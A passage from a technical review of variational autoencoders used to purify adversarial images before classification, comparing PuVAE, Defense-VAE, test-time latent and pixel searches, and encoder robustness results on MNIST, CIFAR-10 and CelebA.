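The classification loss rises when a classifier mislabels the reconstruction, which discourages PuVAE from discarding faint features that identify the class. This loss has 1,000 times the weight of the reconstruction loss, although the raw sizes of the losses also matter. It may reduce robustness, because a purifier that learns to preserve the features the classifier relies on may also preserve perturbations of them.

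Hwang and colleagues set the scale of the random noise in the code to 0.1, where a standard VAE uses 1, so each image gets nearly the same output on every run. If the reduced scale also applies during training, it weakens the compression, because the KL formula still assumes the full noise. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 1 then adds only 0.5 nats to the KL term, although its noise has a standard deviation of just 0.1. In a standard VAE, the same precision would require σ = 0.1, which adds 2.3 nats.

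In Hwang and colleagues' example images, a slanted handwritten 1 keeps its slant after purification, so the output isn't just a generic image of the class. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was only 31.70% to 36.36%. RMSE may be a poor guide to class in photographs, where background and lighting account for many of the pixel differences, so a truck and a car on the same grey road can have a lower RMSE than two trucks.

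PuVAE took 0.11 seconds to purify a batch of 128 MNIST images, while Defense-GAN took 14.80 seconds, about 135 times as long. The journal version by Hwang and colleagues gives a ratio of approximately 130. Li and Ji timed Defense-VAE at 9.03 seconds for 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and Defense-GAN at 441.81 seconds, a ratio of about 49. The absolute times are not directly comparable because the set-ups differed, and Defense-GAN itself took almost four times as long per image in Li and Ji's test. PuVAE generates one candidate per class, so its computation grows with the number of classes, and a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 candidates per image.

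### Damage from the attack and damage from reconstruction

Both papers report "white-box" results, but the attackers seem to have known only the classifier. Hwang and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as "created from the target classifier". Li and Ji likewise describe attacks on the target classifier and do not mention taking gradients through the VAE. These are classifier-only attacks, so the results do not show how the defences perform against a full-pipeline attack. If Li and Ji reused the same attacked images for all three versions of their defence, the attacker in the second and third versions did not know the final classifier either, which could account for part of the gain.

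Neither Li and Ji nor the PuVAE preprint reports clean accuracy with the purifier in place. Li and Ji's "No Attack" column is for the classifier alone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 78.63% on clean images to 44.27% on purified attacked ones, and this 34-point loss could come from perturbations that survived, from detail that Defense-VAE destroyed, or from both. The plain version's averages are similar under all three attacks, at 45.5% for FGSM, 43.0% for RAND-FGSM and 44.3% for Carlini-Wagner, which would make sense if reconstruction caused much of the loss whatever the perturbation.

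*Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification* (Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji, 2026) tested Defense-VAE on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, against 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Without a purifier, the classifier's accuracy was 94.40% on clean images and 0.03% under attack. With Defense-VAE, it was 67.47% on clean images and 65.92% when the attack targeted only the classifier. Reconstruction therefore lowered accuracy by about 27 points, and the attack lowered it by only about 1.5 more. When the attack targeted the purifier as well, accuracy fell to 0.71%.

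We can't apply this split directly to Li and Ji's results, because they used a much larger perturbation budget, and a larger perturbation may itself do more damage. Matsumura and colleagues also don't specify which attacks they used to train their copy of Defense-VAE. Still, their result makes it likely that lost detail explains a large part of the gap on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, reconstruction lowers accuracy much less. Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, reimplemented Defense-VAE and included a single-pixel attack that was practically harmless, since the undefended classifier scored 99.77% on the altered images. When plain Defense-VAE purified the images first, the classifier scored 98.45%. Using this figure in place of the missing clean accuracy, reconstruction lowers accuracy by a little over one point. Accuracy against FGSM, a stronger attack, was another 1.7 points lower, at 96.75%.

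### Attacked pairs or clean images

Training on attacked pairs should reduce sensitivity to attacks, and on CIFAR-10 Defense-VAE lost very little accuracy to the classifier-only attack. For the same comparison, Matsumura and colleagues also trained a VAE on clean images only, with an extra loss that pulls each code towards a fixed centre for its class. With a lenient detector that rejected only about 1% of inputs, this VAE scored 79.47% on clean images and 72.83% under the same attack. Its accuracy fell by more than six points, about four times as much as Defense-VAE's, but it started 12 points higher and finished seven points ahead. The two models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attacked pairs, but it does show that the purifier that loses the least accuracy to an attack can still be the less accurate one under that attack.

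In *Def-VAE*, Li, Wu and Yan (2025) also train on clean images only. They use the VAE's latent representation to detect anomalous inputs and infer their original class, and they claim that the defence depends on neither the classifier nor the attack. That claim needs care, because a defence trained without reference to any attack can still fail against one designed to defeat it.

Morlock and Wang kept Defense-VAE's attacked pairs and tried two additions to the loss, separately and together. One is a classification loss on the reconstruction, much like PuVAE's. The other pulls each code towards the centre of its class and away from the other centres, so that a perturbation must move a code further to reach those of another digit. The classification loss raised accuracy against FGSM from 96.75% to 98.99%. It also helped against two attacks absent from training, PGD and a version of FGSM that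 takes many steps with momentum, against which plain Defense-VAE already scored 97.25% and 96.30%. Both are close relatives of the FGSM examples in the training set, so these results don't contradict the collapse that Li and Ji saw against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The gains disappeared when Morlock and Wang attacked the purifier's code space. Their attack searches for two codes whose decoded images are close in ℓ2 distance but get different labels. Plain Defense-VAE scored 44.43%, the version with the centre-based loss 43.45%, and the version with the classification loss 38.60%. Morlock and Wang conjecture that the attack moves codes out of their well-separated clusters towards other digits, which would do more damage in a more orderly code space.

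They also question the test, because an ℓ2 limit doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its identity. In one of their examples, the attacked image, at a distance of 3.82, looks like a different digit. A classifier that gives the new digit's label is then right, but the test counts it as wrong. Some of the errors may therefore come from wrong labels, and we can't tell how many unless people relabel the attacked images.

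## Purifying an image by optimisation at test time

Defense-VAE and PuVAE take each latent code directly from the encoder. A defender can instead search at test time for a small change to the pixels that raises the ELBO, a latent code that gives the same pixels a higher ELBO, or the class whose own VAE gives the image the highest ELBO. Correcting the pixels or the code leaves the final decision to a classifier, which an attacker can still target. Choosing between class-specific VAEs needs no separate classifier. All these searches take far more computation than a single pass.

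### Correcting the pixels

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, add a classification head to a VAE. The head is a small network that predicts the class from the code z, so one encoder serves both the decoder and the classifier. Training maximises

ELBO + λ · E[log h(y|z)]

where h(y|z) is the probability that the head gives to the true class y, and λ is 8. The aim is for decoder and head to interpret each code in the same way. If an attack on a picture of a 7 moves the code so that the head predicts a 2, the decoder should draw a 2 as well, and the ELBO drops because a 2 is a poor reconstruction of a 7.

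The search looks for a correction ε to the pixels of the input x̂:

1. Draw a random starting value for ε, with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the ELBO at x̂ + ε with respect to the pixels, and move every entry of ε by 1/255 or 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip ε to the budget of 8/255 and x̂ + ε to valid pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 32 updates are complete.
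5. Do all this from 16 random starts and keep the corrected image with the best score.

The encoder and head then classify the corrected image. The update rule is the same as in PGD, except that the defender increases the ELBO, which needs no label, instead of the classification loss for a known label. The classifier does not receive the decoder's output, so a blurred reconstruction does not directly harm classification. The corrected image keeps the fine detail of the input because no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

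The linear VAE gives a rough idea of where this search moves an image. Its ELBO can equal log p(x), whose slope along a principal direction is −u/v. Here u is the image's position along that direction and v is the variance the model assigns to it, which is λ for a retained direction and s for a dropped one. In the earlier example with s = 0.1, a perturbation of 0.3 along the dropped direction of variance 0.01 changes the slope by 3. The same perturbation along the direction of variance 4 changes the slope by only 0.075, while a clean image at u = 2 already has a slope of 0.5 towards the average. The search therefore responds strongly to perturbations in low-variance directions. In high-variance directions, it mostly pulls both attacked and clean images towards the average image, which should reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

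Minimising reconstruction error alone should disturb clean images less than optimising the ELBO. At the same distance from the average, the ratio of the pull along a retained direction to the pull along a dropped direction is s/λ under the ELBO and (s/λ)² under squared reconstruction error. For the direction of variance 4, these ratios are 0.025 and 0.000625.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures, in per cent, for a small encoder and an attack budget of 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. AutoAttack targets only the encoder and head. The BPDA attacker also runs the search, but computes gradients as if the search returned its input unchanged.

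| Dataset | Model | Search minimises | Clean | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain autoencoder | No search | 90.96 | 0.00 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain autoencoder | Reconstruction loss | 87.80 | 13.74 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | No search | 91.82 | 0.05 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | Reconstruction loss | 78.51 | 51.63 | 43.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | Negative ELBO | 77.97 | 58.78 | 47.43 |
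| SVHN | Plain autoencoder | Reconstruction loss | 93.03 | 44.82 | 7.65 |
| SVHN | VAE | Reconstruction loss | 90.66 | 73.92 | 66.68 |
| SVHN | VAE | Negative ELBO | 86.29 | 73.47 | 64.70 |

Most of the gain comes from how the model was trained. With the same search objective, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA is 0.70% for the plain autoencoder and 43.02% for the VAE. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the simpler datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Attacks on the VAE's head produced visibly abnormal reconstructions. The plain autoencoder still reconstructed attacked images normally while its head misclassified them, so a search for lower reconstruction error had little to correct. On CIFAR-10 the attack lowers the VAE's ELBO less clearly, which they attribute to the images' varied backgrounds.

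The choice of objective matters less, and the evidence on it is mixed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the ELBO is more effective, and under BPDA it adds 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN reconstruction loss alone does better by 2.0 points. Reconstruction loss also gives higher clean accuracy on both datasets, as the linear model suggests, with a gain of 4.4 points on SVHN.

A larger encoder, ResNet-50, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under BPDA to 57.15%, but the search lowered its clean accuracy from 94.82% to 85.12%. The 57.15% may be too high, since BPDA ignores how the correction depends on the input. Yang and colleagues compared it with published results for other defences, including 70.69% for an adversarially trained network and 56.88% for a purifier based on a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in many small denoising steps). These results come from different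 attacks, so the comparison gives only a rough ranking.

The search can also be combined with adversarial training, but its effect is smaller. Without the search, an adversarially trained encoder scored 58.65% under AutoAttack. With the search, it scored 60.52% under BPDA, the strongest attack in that test, and its clean accuracy fell from 87.35% to 85.14%.

Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that raises both the classification loss and the ELBO, so that the attacked image would already score well and the search would change it less. Giving the ELBO more weight made the attack less effective against the classifier and had little effect on accuracy after purification. BPDA reduced accuracy after purification more than this attack did.

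The method works much less well with many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the search lowered clean accuracy from 72.37% to 42.96%, and accuracy under BPDA was 16.87%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. They consider 500 too few to model accurately which codes go with each class. Higher resolution did not cause a similar drop. On CelebA faces of 128 × 128 pixels, labelled male or female, clean accuracy fell only from 97.78% to 96.81%. Accuracy was 93.91% under AutoAttack and 74.02% under BPDA, so an attacker who knew about the search lowered accuracy by about 20 points more, even with only two classes.

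Yang and colleagues estimate that purification takes about a hundred times as much computation as normal inference. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so 32 updates would be enough to account for that figure. The estimate therefore probably covers one starting point, and using 16 would take many times more computation, even if the runs go in parallel. To limit the loss of clean accuracy, Yang and colleagues suggest purifying only the images that a detector flags as attacked. The defence would then also depend on the detector, which an informed attacker can target too.

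### Correcting the code

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, correct the latent code instead of the pixels. They hypothesise that an attack makes the encoder return a code that is improbable under the true posterior p(z|x̂), where x̂ is the attacked image. This posterior is proportional to p(x̂|z)p(z), so it depends only on the decoder and the prior. A perturbation can move the encoder's output a long way, but the correct code still decodes to an image close to x̂, because x̂ differs little from the original image. The defender can therefore start from the encoder's code and move towards codes that are more probable under the decoder and prior.

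They do this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for drawing random samples from a distribution when only its shape is known. It treats U(z) = −log p(x̂|z) − log p(z) as the height of a landscape in which probable codes lie low, and moves the code like a ball rolling over it:

1. Give the code a random momentum.
2. Take 20 small steps, in which the slope of U changes the momentum and the momentum moves the code.
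3. Compare the total energy, meaning height plus kinetic energy, before and after. If it has not risen, keep the new code. If it has risen by ΔH, keep the new code with probability exp(−ΔH) and otherwise go back to the old one.

The defence repeats this 500 times for each MNIST image and 1,000 times for each Fashion-MNIST image. Kuzina and colleagues prefer random sampling to searching for the most probable code because the decoder is trained on sampled codes and because randomness may hinder an attacker.

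They also bound the distance between the corrected codes and the codes the encoder would give the clean image. The bound has three parts: the error from stopping the chain early, the difference between the true posteriors for the clean and attacked images, and the encoder's own error on the clean image. More HMC rounds reduce only the first part. The difference between the posteriors vanishes as the perturbation shrinks to zero, but this result does not bound the difference at a budget such as 0.1.

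In one set of tests, the attacker tried to change the code as much as possible. Kuzina and colleagues used multiscale SSIM to compare the reconstructions of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, HMC raised the similarity from 0.70 to 0.88 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and from 0.36 to 0.76 at a budget of 0.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was only 0.07 at both budgets. HMC also reduced the squared error of clean reconstructions on MNIST from 578.7 to 478.1.

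Results were worse for classification. Kuzina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's mean codes and attacked it ten times on each of 50 test images, with a budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ColorMNIST consists of MNIST digits in seven colours, with separate tasks for classifying digit and colour.

| Task | Clean, no correction | Clean, with HMC | Attacked, no correction | Attacked, with HMC |
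|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 76 | 8 | 25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78 | 56 | 0 | 14 |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 100 | 42 | 4 | 16 |
| ColorMNIST, colour | 100 | 100 | 6 | 68 |

The method reconstructs unattacked images more accurately but lowers classification accuracy on them by 14 to 58 points on every task except colour. The abstract's claim that performance on unattacked inputs does not decrease is therefore true only of reconstruction error. Classification accuracy probably falls because the classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, while HMC supplies samples from a different distribution. Retraining the classifier on corrected codes would test this explanation and might recover part of the lost accuracy, as retraining on reconstructions did for Li and Ji.

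These attackers did not know of the correction. Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attacker that ran HMC itself and maximised the distance between the corrected codes. The attacks failed at small budgets. At large ones they changed the digit itself, in one case turning a 4 into a 9, so the new reconstruction matched the new image. We hope to see this from a robust model, but the test was lenient. The attacker took only 50 gradient steps, each step involved a new random chain, and the attack targeted the code rather than the class label. Noisy gradients may partly explain why the attacks failed.

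With 500 rounds, the correction took about 0.05 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 500 times as long as the VAE alone. Most of the improvement came within the first 100 rounds. On CelebA faces, with a much larger VAE, 1,000 rounds took 63 seconds per image.

### Searching for the class

A classifier placed behind a purifier remains as vulnerable as before, and an attacker need only find an input whose purified version fools it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, use this argument against defences such as Defense-GAN and MagNet, and remove the separate classifier. Their method, analysis by synthesis, trains one VAE for each digit on images of that digit alone. To classify an image, it asks how well each VAE can generate something close to it:

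score for class y = max over z of [log p(x|z, y) − KL(N(z, σ) ‖ N(0, 1))]

The KL term lowers the score of codes far from the centre of the prior, so a VAE for the digit 3 gets a low score if it needs a very unusual code to imitate an 8. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. PuVAE, by contrast, compares candidates without using the prior, and a classifier makes the final decision.

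Schott and colleagues use the encoders only in training, because an encoder is a network that an attacker can fool. At test time, they try 8,000 random codes in each VAE and improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. For ten digits, this takes 80,000 random codes and 500 gradient steps per image. A final formula turns the scores into probabilities and adds a small constant to every class, so that an image that no VAE fits well gets nearly equal probabilities instead of a confident label.

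Dropping the encoder makes it possible to derive a guarantee. Let D be the ℓ2 distance from a clean image to its best reconstruction by the correct VAE, and d the smallest distance to anything that a wrong VAE can generate. An attack of length ε can raise the correct VAE's distance to at most D + ε, since the old code is still available, and lower the wrong VAE's distance to no less than d − ε. If we leave out the KL terms, the correct class wins as long as

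ε < (d − D)/2

For D = 2 and d = 5, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the result. Unlike the similar argument for PuVAE, this one covers every candidate the wrong VAE can produce. But it assumes that the search finds the best code, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. Schott and colleagues nevertheless consider their estimates very tight, because the code space is smooth and has few dimensions.

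According to this formula, the method is more robust when the correct VAE reconstructs the image well and the wrong VAEs reconstruct it poorly. A decoder flexible enough to draw any digit would bring both distances near zero and leave no margin. The average reconstruction error over the dataset does not measure this contrast between classes.

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on the model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Some attacks used gradients, some used only the model's decisions, and some transferred perturbations from a substitute model. They also designed an attack specifically for this model. The attack finds the most likely wrong class, moves the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction, repeats this until the label changes, and then shrinks the perturbation as far as possible.

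They report that their model is more robust on MNIST than any earlier one to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and to changes to a few pixels. Most successful attacks on it moved the image visibly towards the boundary between two digits. Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, was about as vulnerable as an undefended network to ℓ2 attacks and to changes to a few pixels.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues is the most robust, but at 0.35 the most robust would be a variant of analysis by synthesis that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding alone is a strong defence on MNIST, because the pixels are nearly binary and rounding usually removes any change below 0.5. Schott and colleagues found that an ordinary network with rounded inputs came close to the ℓ∞ robustness of adversarial training. The rounding variant's ℓ∞ result is therefore weak evidence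 of how VAEs would do on photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks may exist and promised to release the trained model so that others could test it.

### Searches with other generative models

Newer methods keep the search and replace the VAE. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, search for codes in a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns random noise into an image in one step. The same noise always gives the same image, so the noise can serve as a code. Their method, CMAP, draws several random codes for each input and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

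absolute pixel error − α · SSIM + β · (mismatch with the prior)

It then generates an image from each code, classifies all of them and takes a vote.

The objective resembles a negative ELBO, with a reconstruction term and a term that ties the codes to a Gaussian prior. This prior term compares the mean and spread of the whole group of codes with those of the prior, whereas the ELBO's KL term applies to each image's code distribution separately. CMAP also has no encoder and no narrow code. Its noise has as many values as the image, so the generator can reproduce almost anything if the search runs long enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that too many steps make the generated image match the attacked one, including the perturbation, and they add the prior term to prevent this. Samangouei and colleagues saw the same overfitting in Defense-GAN's search under FGSM attacks.

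Zhang and colleagues report gains over earlier defences on CIFAR-10 of up to 18.73 points against PGD with EOT and up to 6.54 points against AutoAttack. They argue that gradient-based attacks have trouble with CMAP because the image does not feed directly into the generator. But an obstacle to computing gradients does not show that harmful perturbations are absent. However, they also designed an attack for CMAP, and report that CMAP held up well against it.

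Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) return to correcting pixels in *PurSAMERE*, but use a denoising network instead of a VAE. They add Gaussian noise to a candidate image, use the network to estimate the noise-free image, and measure the squared distance between the candidate and the estimate. They then search for a nearby image for which this distance, averaged over four noise draws, is small. As in Yang and colleagues' method, reconstruction error indicates whether an image is plausible. PurSAMERE has no code or prior over codes, so it relies on the denoiser alone to model plausible images.

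Averaging over noise gives the score a useful property. For noise of small standard deviation σ, the error divided by σ² is approximately

d + σ²(‖s(x)‖² + 2 tr ∇s(x))

where d is now the number of pixel values, s(x) is the gradient of the log-density of images, and the trace adds up the curvature of the log-density in every direction. The first term in the brackets is zero where the density is level, at a peak, a valley or a saddle. The second is lowest where the density curves downwards, so the sum favours peaks. An imperfect denoiser can create narrow false minima, and the search tries to avoid them by computing each gradient at a slightly worse point nearby.

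Hoang and colleagues fix the random noise so that the purifier always gives the same output for the same image, and they reveal this noise to the attacker. They also train the classifier on both purified and ordinary images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three ℓ2 search radii under 20-step attacks at 8/255.

| Search radius | Clean | Classifier-only PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
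| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

An attack at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so even the smallest radius is large enough to undo it. Against BPDA, the largest radius is better than the smallest by almost 21 points, but it loses 5.5 points on clean images. A defender who tuned the search on classifier-only attacks would choose the smallest radius instead. With 200 attack steps on 1,000 test images, accuracy at radius 3 was 67.9%. All of these BPDA attacks treat the search as if it returned its input unchanged, so an attacker with a better approximation of the search's gradient might do more damage.

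## Encoder design and sensitivity to perturbation

Schott and colleagues removed the encoders from their classifier at test time because attackers can fool an encoder, just as they can fool any other network. A single-pass purifier needs its encoder, and its decoder receives only the code. If a small perturbation moves the code of a 7 to a point that decodes to a 2, the classifier receives a clean image of a 2 and cannot recover the right label. The sensitivity ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖ therefore depends on how far the perturbation moves the code and how much the decoded image changes in response.

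### Attacks on the code

An attacker can exploit this without any labels or classifier. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses another image x′ and looks for a small perturbation that gives x the same code distribution as x′:

minimise KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|x′)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c

If the two distributions match, the decoder draws x′. In an untargeted attack, the attacker pushes the code as far as possible from where it started:

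maximise the distance between q(z|x + δ) and q(z|x), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, simplify the untargeted attack by treating the encoder as locally linear. A perturbation δ then moves the mean code by Jδ, where J is now the matrix of derivatives of the mean code with respect to the pixels. The best δ of a given length points in the direction in which the mean code changes fastest, and the attacker can find it without the decoder.

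In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) trace attempts to make a VAE reconstruct an image of the attacker's choice to Tabacof and colleagues (2016), Kos and colleagues (2017) and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018). Kos and colleagues also tried raising the target image's ELBO directly, but Willetts and colleagues considered matching the target's latent code the most effective attack known. In their own demonstration, a small change to a photograph of Hugh Jackman made a standard VAE reconstruct a face much like Anna Wintour's.

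In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) attack the reconstruction instead of the latent code. In their "maximum damage" attack, they search for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the clean reconstruction, which is the most direct test of a purifier's sensitivity.

### What the ELBO leaves open

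Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, built a toy VAE to show why the encoder is fragile. It has finite lists of possible images and codes, so the encoder and decoder are just tables of probabilities. The ELBO for a whole dataset weights each image's row in the encoder table by the number of times the image occurs. An image that never occurs has weight zero, so its row keeps its random starting values throughout training. After training, the decoder table was smooth, with similar images for neighbouring codes, but the encoder table was not. Cemgil and colleagues conclude that a good decoder is not evidence of a robust encoder.

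The toy example overstates the problem, because a real encoder uses the same weights for every image, so training on one image also affects its response to similar ones. But real VAEs are fragile too. Cemgil and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the mean codes of an ordinary VAE to recognise 17 attributes of CelebA faces. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 98% on clean images but fell to 0.0% for every attribute under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

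### Code size and convolutions

Willetts and colleagues found that the size of the code had little effect on the success of targeted attacks, although a narrower code transmits less and might be expected to resist them better. They varied the code from 4 to 128 dimensions on three sets of computer-generated images. They measured how closely the attacker could match the target's code, so the result does not rule out an effect on the reconstructions. The linear model may explain the finding, because any dimensions beyond the number of directions whose variance exceeds βs collapse and change neither the clean error nor the gain.

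The type of network also seems to matter less than the training objective. On MNIST, Cemgil and colleagues found a convolutional encoder somewhat more robust than a fully connected one, but the ordinary VAE was not robust with either.

A convolutional encoder can cover a large area of the image with strided or dilated convolutions, and the choice can affect how a fine perturbation passes through it. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time, so its output is smaller. A dilated convolution applies its filter to pixels that lie apart but still produces an output at every position. Suppose an attacker adds +ε and −ε to alternate pixels along a row, and a filter sums three neighbouring pixels. The sums also alternate between changes of +ε and −ε. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps every other sum, and all of those change by +ε. The fine pattern has become a uniform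 shift, which later layers cannot distinguish from a real change in brightness. If a dilated filter instead sums three pixels spaced two apart, its outputs alternate between changes of +3ε and −3ε, which a later layer can average away.

The trained weights can cancel this advantage. A strided filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ removes the pattern before the layer skips any position, and a layer after a dilated filter may amplify the pattern instead of averaging it. Dilation also preserves more fine detail until the last layer, which could lower the clean error if the code has room for it. PuVAE has a dilated encoder and Kuzina and colleagues attacked a strided one, but the two VAEs differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which layout is safer.

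### Noise in the code

Willetts and colleagues argue that noise in the code makes a VAE harder to attack because it stops the decoder from using the codes like a lookup table, where neighbouring entries can hold completely different images.

Camuto and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They first needed a definition of robustness, because almost any change to the input changes a VAE's output slightly, and a VAE that samples its code gives varying outputs even for the same input. They call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction of the perturbed image is more likely than not to fall within an ℓ2 distance r of g(μ), the image decoded from the clean mean code. The margin is the perturbation length below which this always holds. For small perturbations, they prove that

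margin ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and p is the probability that a sampled reconstruction of the clean image falls within r of g(μ). The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.977 gives 2. The slope ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of the mean code.

The proof assumes the worst possible decoder, in which a flat boundary separates codes that decode to acceptable images from codes that do not. If σ = 0.1 and p = 0.977, this boundary lies 0.2 from the mean code. The attacker must move the mean by 0.2 before half of the samples cross the boundary. If ‖J‖ = 2, that takes a perturbation of at least 0.1.

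Doubling σ doubles the margin only if p stays the same. If the boundary stays 0.2 from the mean and σ rises to 0.2, p falls to 0.841, Φ⁻¹(p) falls to 1 and the margin is still 0.1. Adding noise to a finished VAE therefore gives no extra protection in this worst case. Noise during training can help, because the decoder can learn to accept a wider range of codes and so move the boundary outwards.

Camuto and colleagues' experiment fits this reading. They trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation, and the measured margin grew with the constant. Too much noise ruins the clean reconstructions, and r-robustness then fails even without an attack. They also tried to reduce the slope by penalising ‖J‖ directly, but this made the VAE a worse generative model. The theorem assumes that an attack changes the mean code but not σ. In their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST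 and CIFAR-10, most of the damage came through the mean, which supports this assumption.

A purifier can therefore benefit from noise in training and still decode the mean at test time. In the linear model, sampling at test time increased the clean error without reducing the average shift. Noise may not be necessary, even in training. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues propose a deterministic autoencoder and claim that it performs better in image generation and robustness.

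### The weight β

Camuto and colleagues show that a larger β raises σ and lowers the slope, both of which improve the bound. The best encoder distribution for a given decoder is proportional to p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β), which approaches the prior as β grows. On MNIST, the measured margin rose with β across the dataset.

In the linear example, along the direction of variance 1 with s = 0.1 and r = 1, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the bound from about 1.0 to 1.7, but the clean reconstruction keeps only 50% of the image's deviation from the average instead of 90%.

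Kuzina and colleagues had less success with large β. They trained VAEs with a 128-dimensional code on Fashion-MNIST and made 500 targeted attacks, pairing each of 50 original images with each of ten targets and limiting perturbations to length 1. The table gives the KL term and the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of unattacked test images, both in nats.

| β | KL term | Negative log-likelihood |
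|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 234.9 |
| 1 | 15.1 | 233.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 235.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 239.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 250.6 |

As β rose, the attacks moved the code distribution less, measured by a symmetric KL divergence. But the attacked reconstructions still looked more like the target than like the original. Untargeted attacks gave a similar result, and some succeeded even at large β.

Part of the apparent improvement in the code may come from measuring it with KL divergence. If two Gaussian distributions have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, their KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.5 counts as 12.5 nats at σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 nats at σ = 0.5. Because a higher β increases σ, the divergence can fall even if the attack moves the mean code just as far. The results do not contradict those of Camuto and colleagues, because a margin can grow and still be smaller than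 the perturbation.

### Training for a smooth encoder

Cemgil and colleagues fill the gap in the ELBO by training the encoder on attacked images as well. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training image x and run PGD to find an image x′, within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, whose code distribution is as far as possible from that of x.
2. Encode both images.
3. Decode only the code of x and compute the reconstruction error.
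4. Add penalties for codes far from the prior and for the distance between the two code distributions.

The method uses a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians with independent dimensions, its square is ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖². Unlike the KL divergence, it does not shrink merely because both distributions are wide. Like Defense-VAE, the method uses pairs of clean and attacked images, but its attacks adapt to the encoder during training and require no classifier.

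The table compares the ordinary VAE with the smooth encoder on seven of the 17 CelebA tasks. It gives the linear classifiers' accuracy in per cent under 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 0.1.

| Attribute | VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| Straight hair | 79.1 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
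| Blond hair | 92.4 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Wavy hair | 71.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 81.1 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy under attack rose from zero to between 0.6% and 86.5%. The highest figures are less impressive than they look because few of the celebrities are bald. A classifier that always answers "not bald" is therefore right nearly every time, and one that strongly favours one answer is hard to push to the other. On smiling and gender, where both answers are common, the attack still succeeded almost every time. But the ordinary VAE scored 0.0% under attack even on baldness, so the new training clearly made the codes less sensitive.

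The attacks that still worked were of a different kind. One that aimed to make the classifier detect a moustache added a visible beard to the face, and the reconstruction showed a man with a beard and moustache. A faithful purifier should reproduce such a change, as it should on-manifold perturbations in general.

The strength of the attack mattered in both training and testing. Training with random perturbations helped only slightly. In testing, accuracy was typically much higher under 50 PGD steps without restarts than under 100 steps with ten restarts, so an even stronger attack might lower the figures in the table. Cemgil and colleagues used at most 50 steps in the training attacks they describe, because stronger attacks were impractical.

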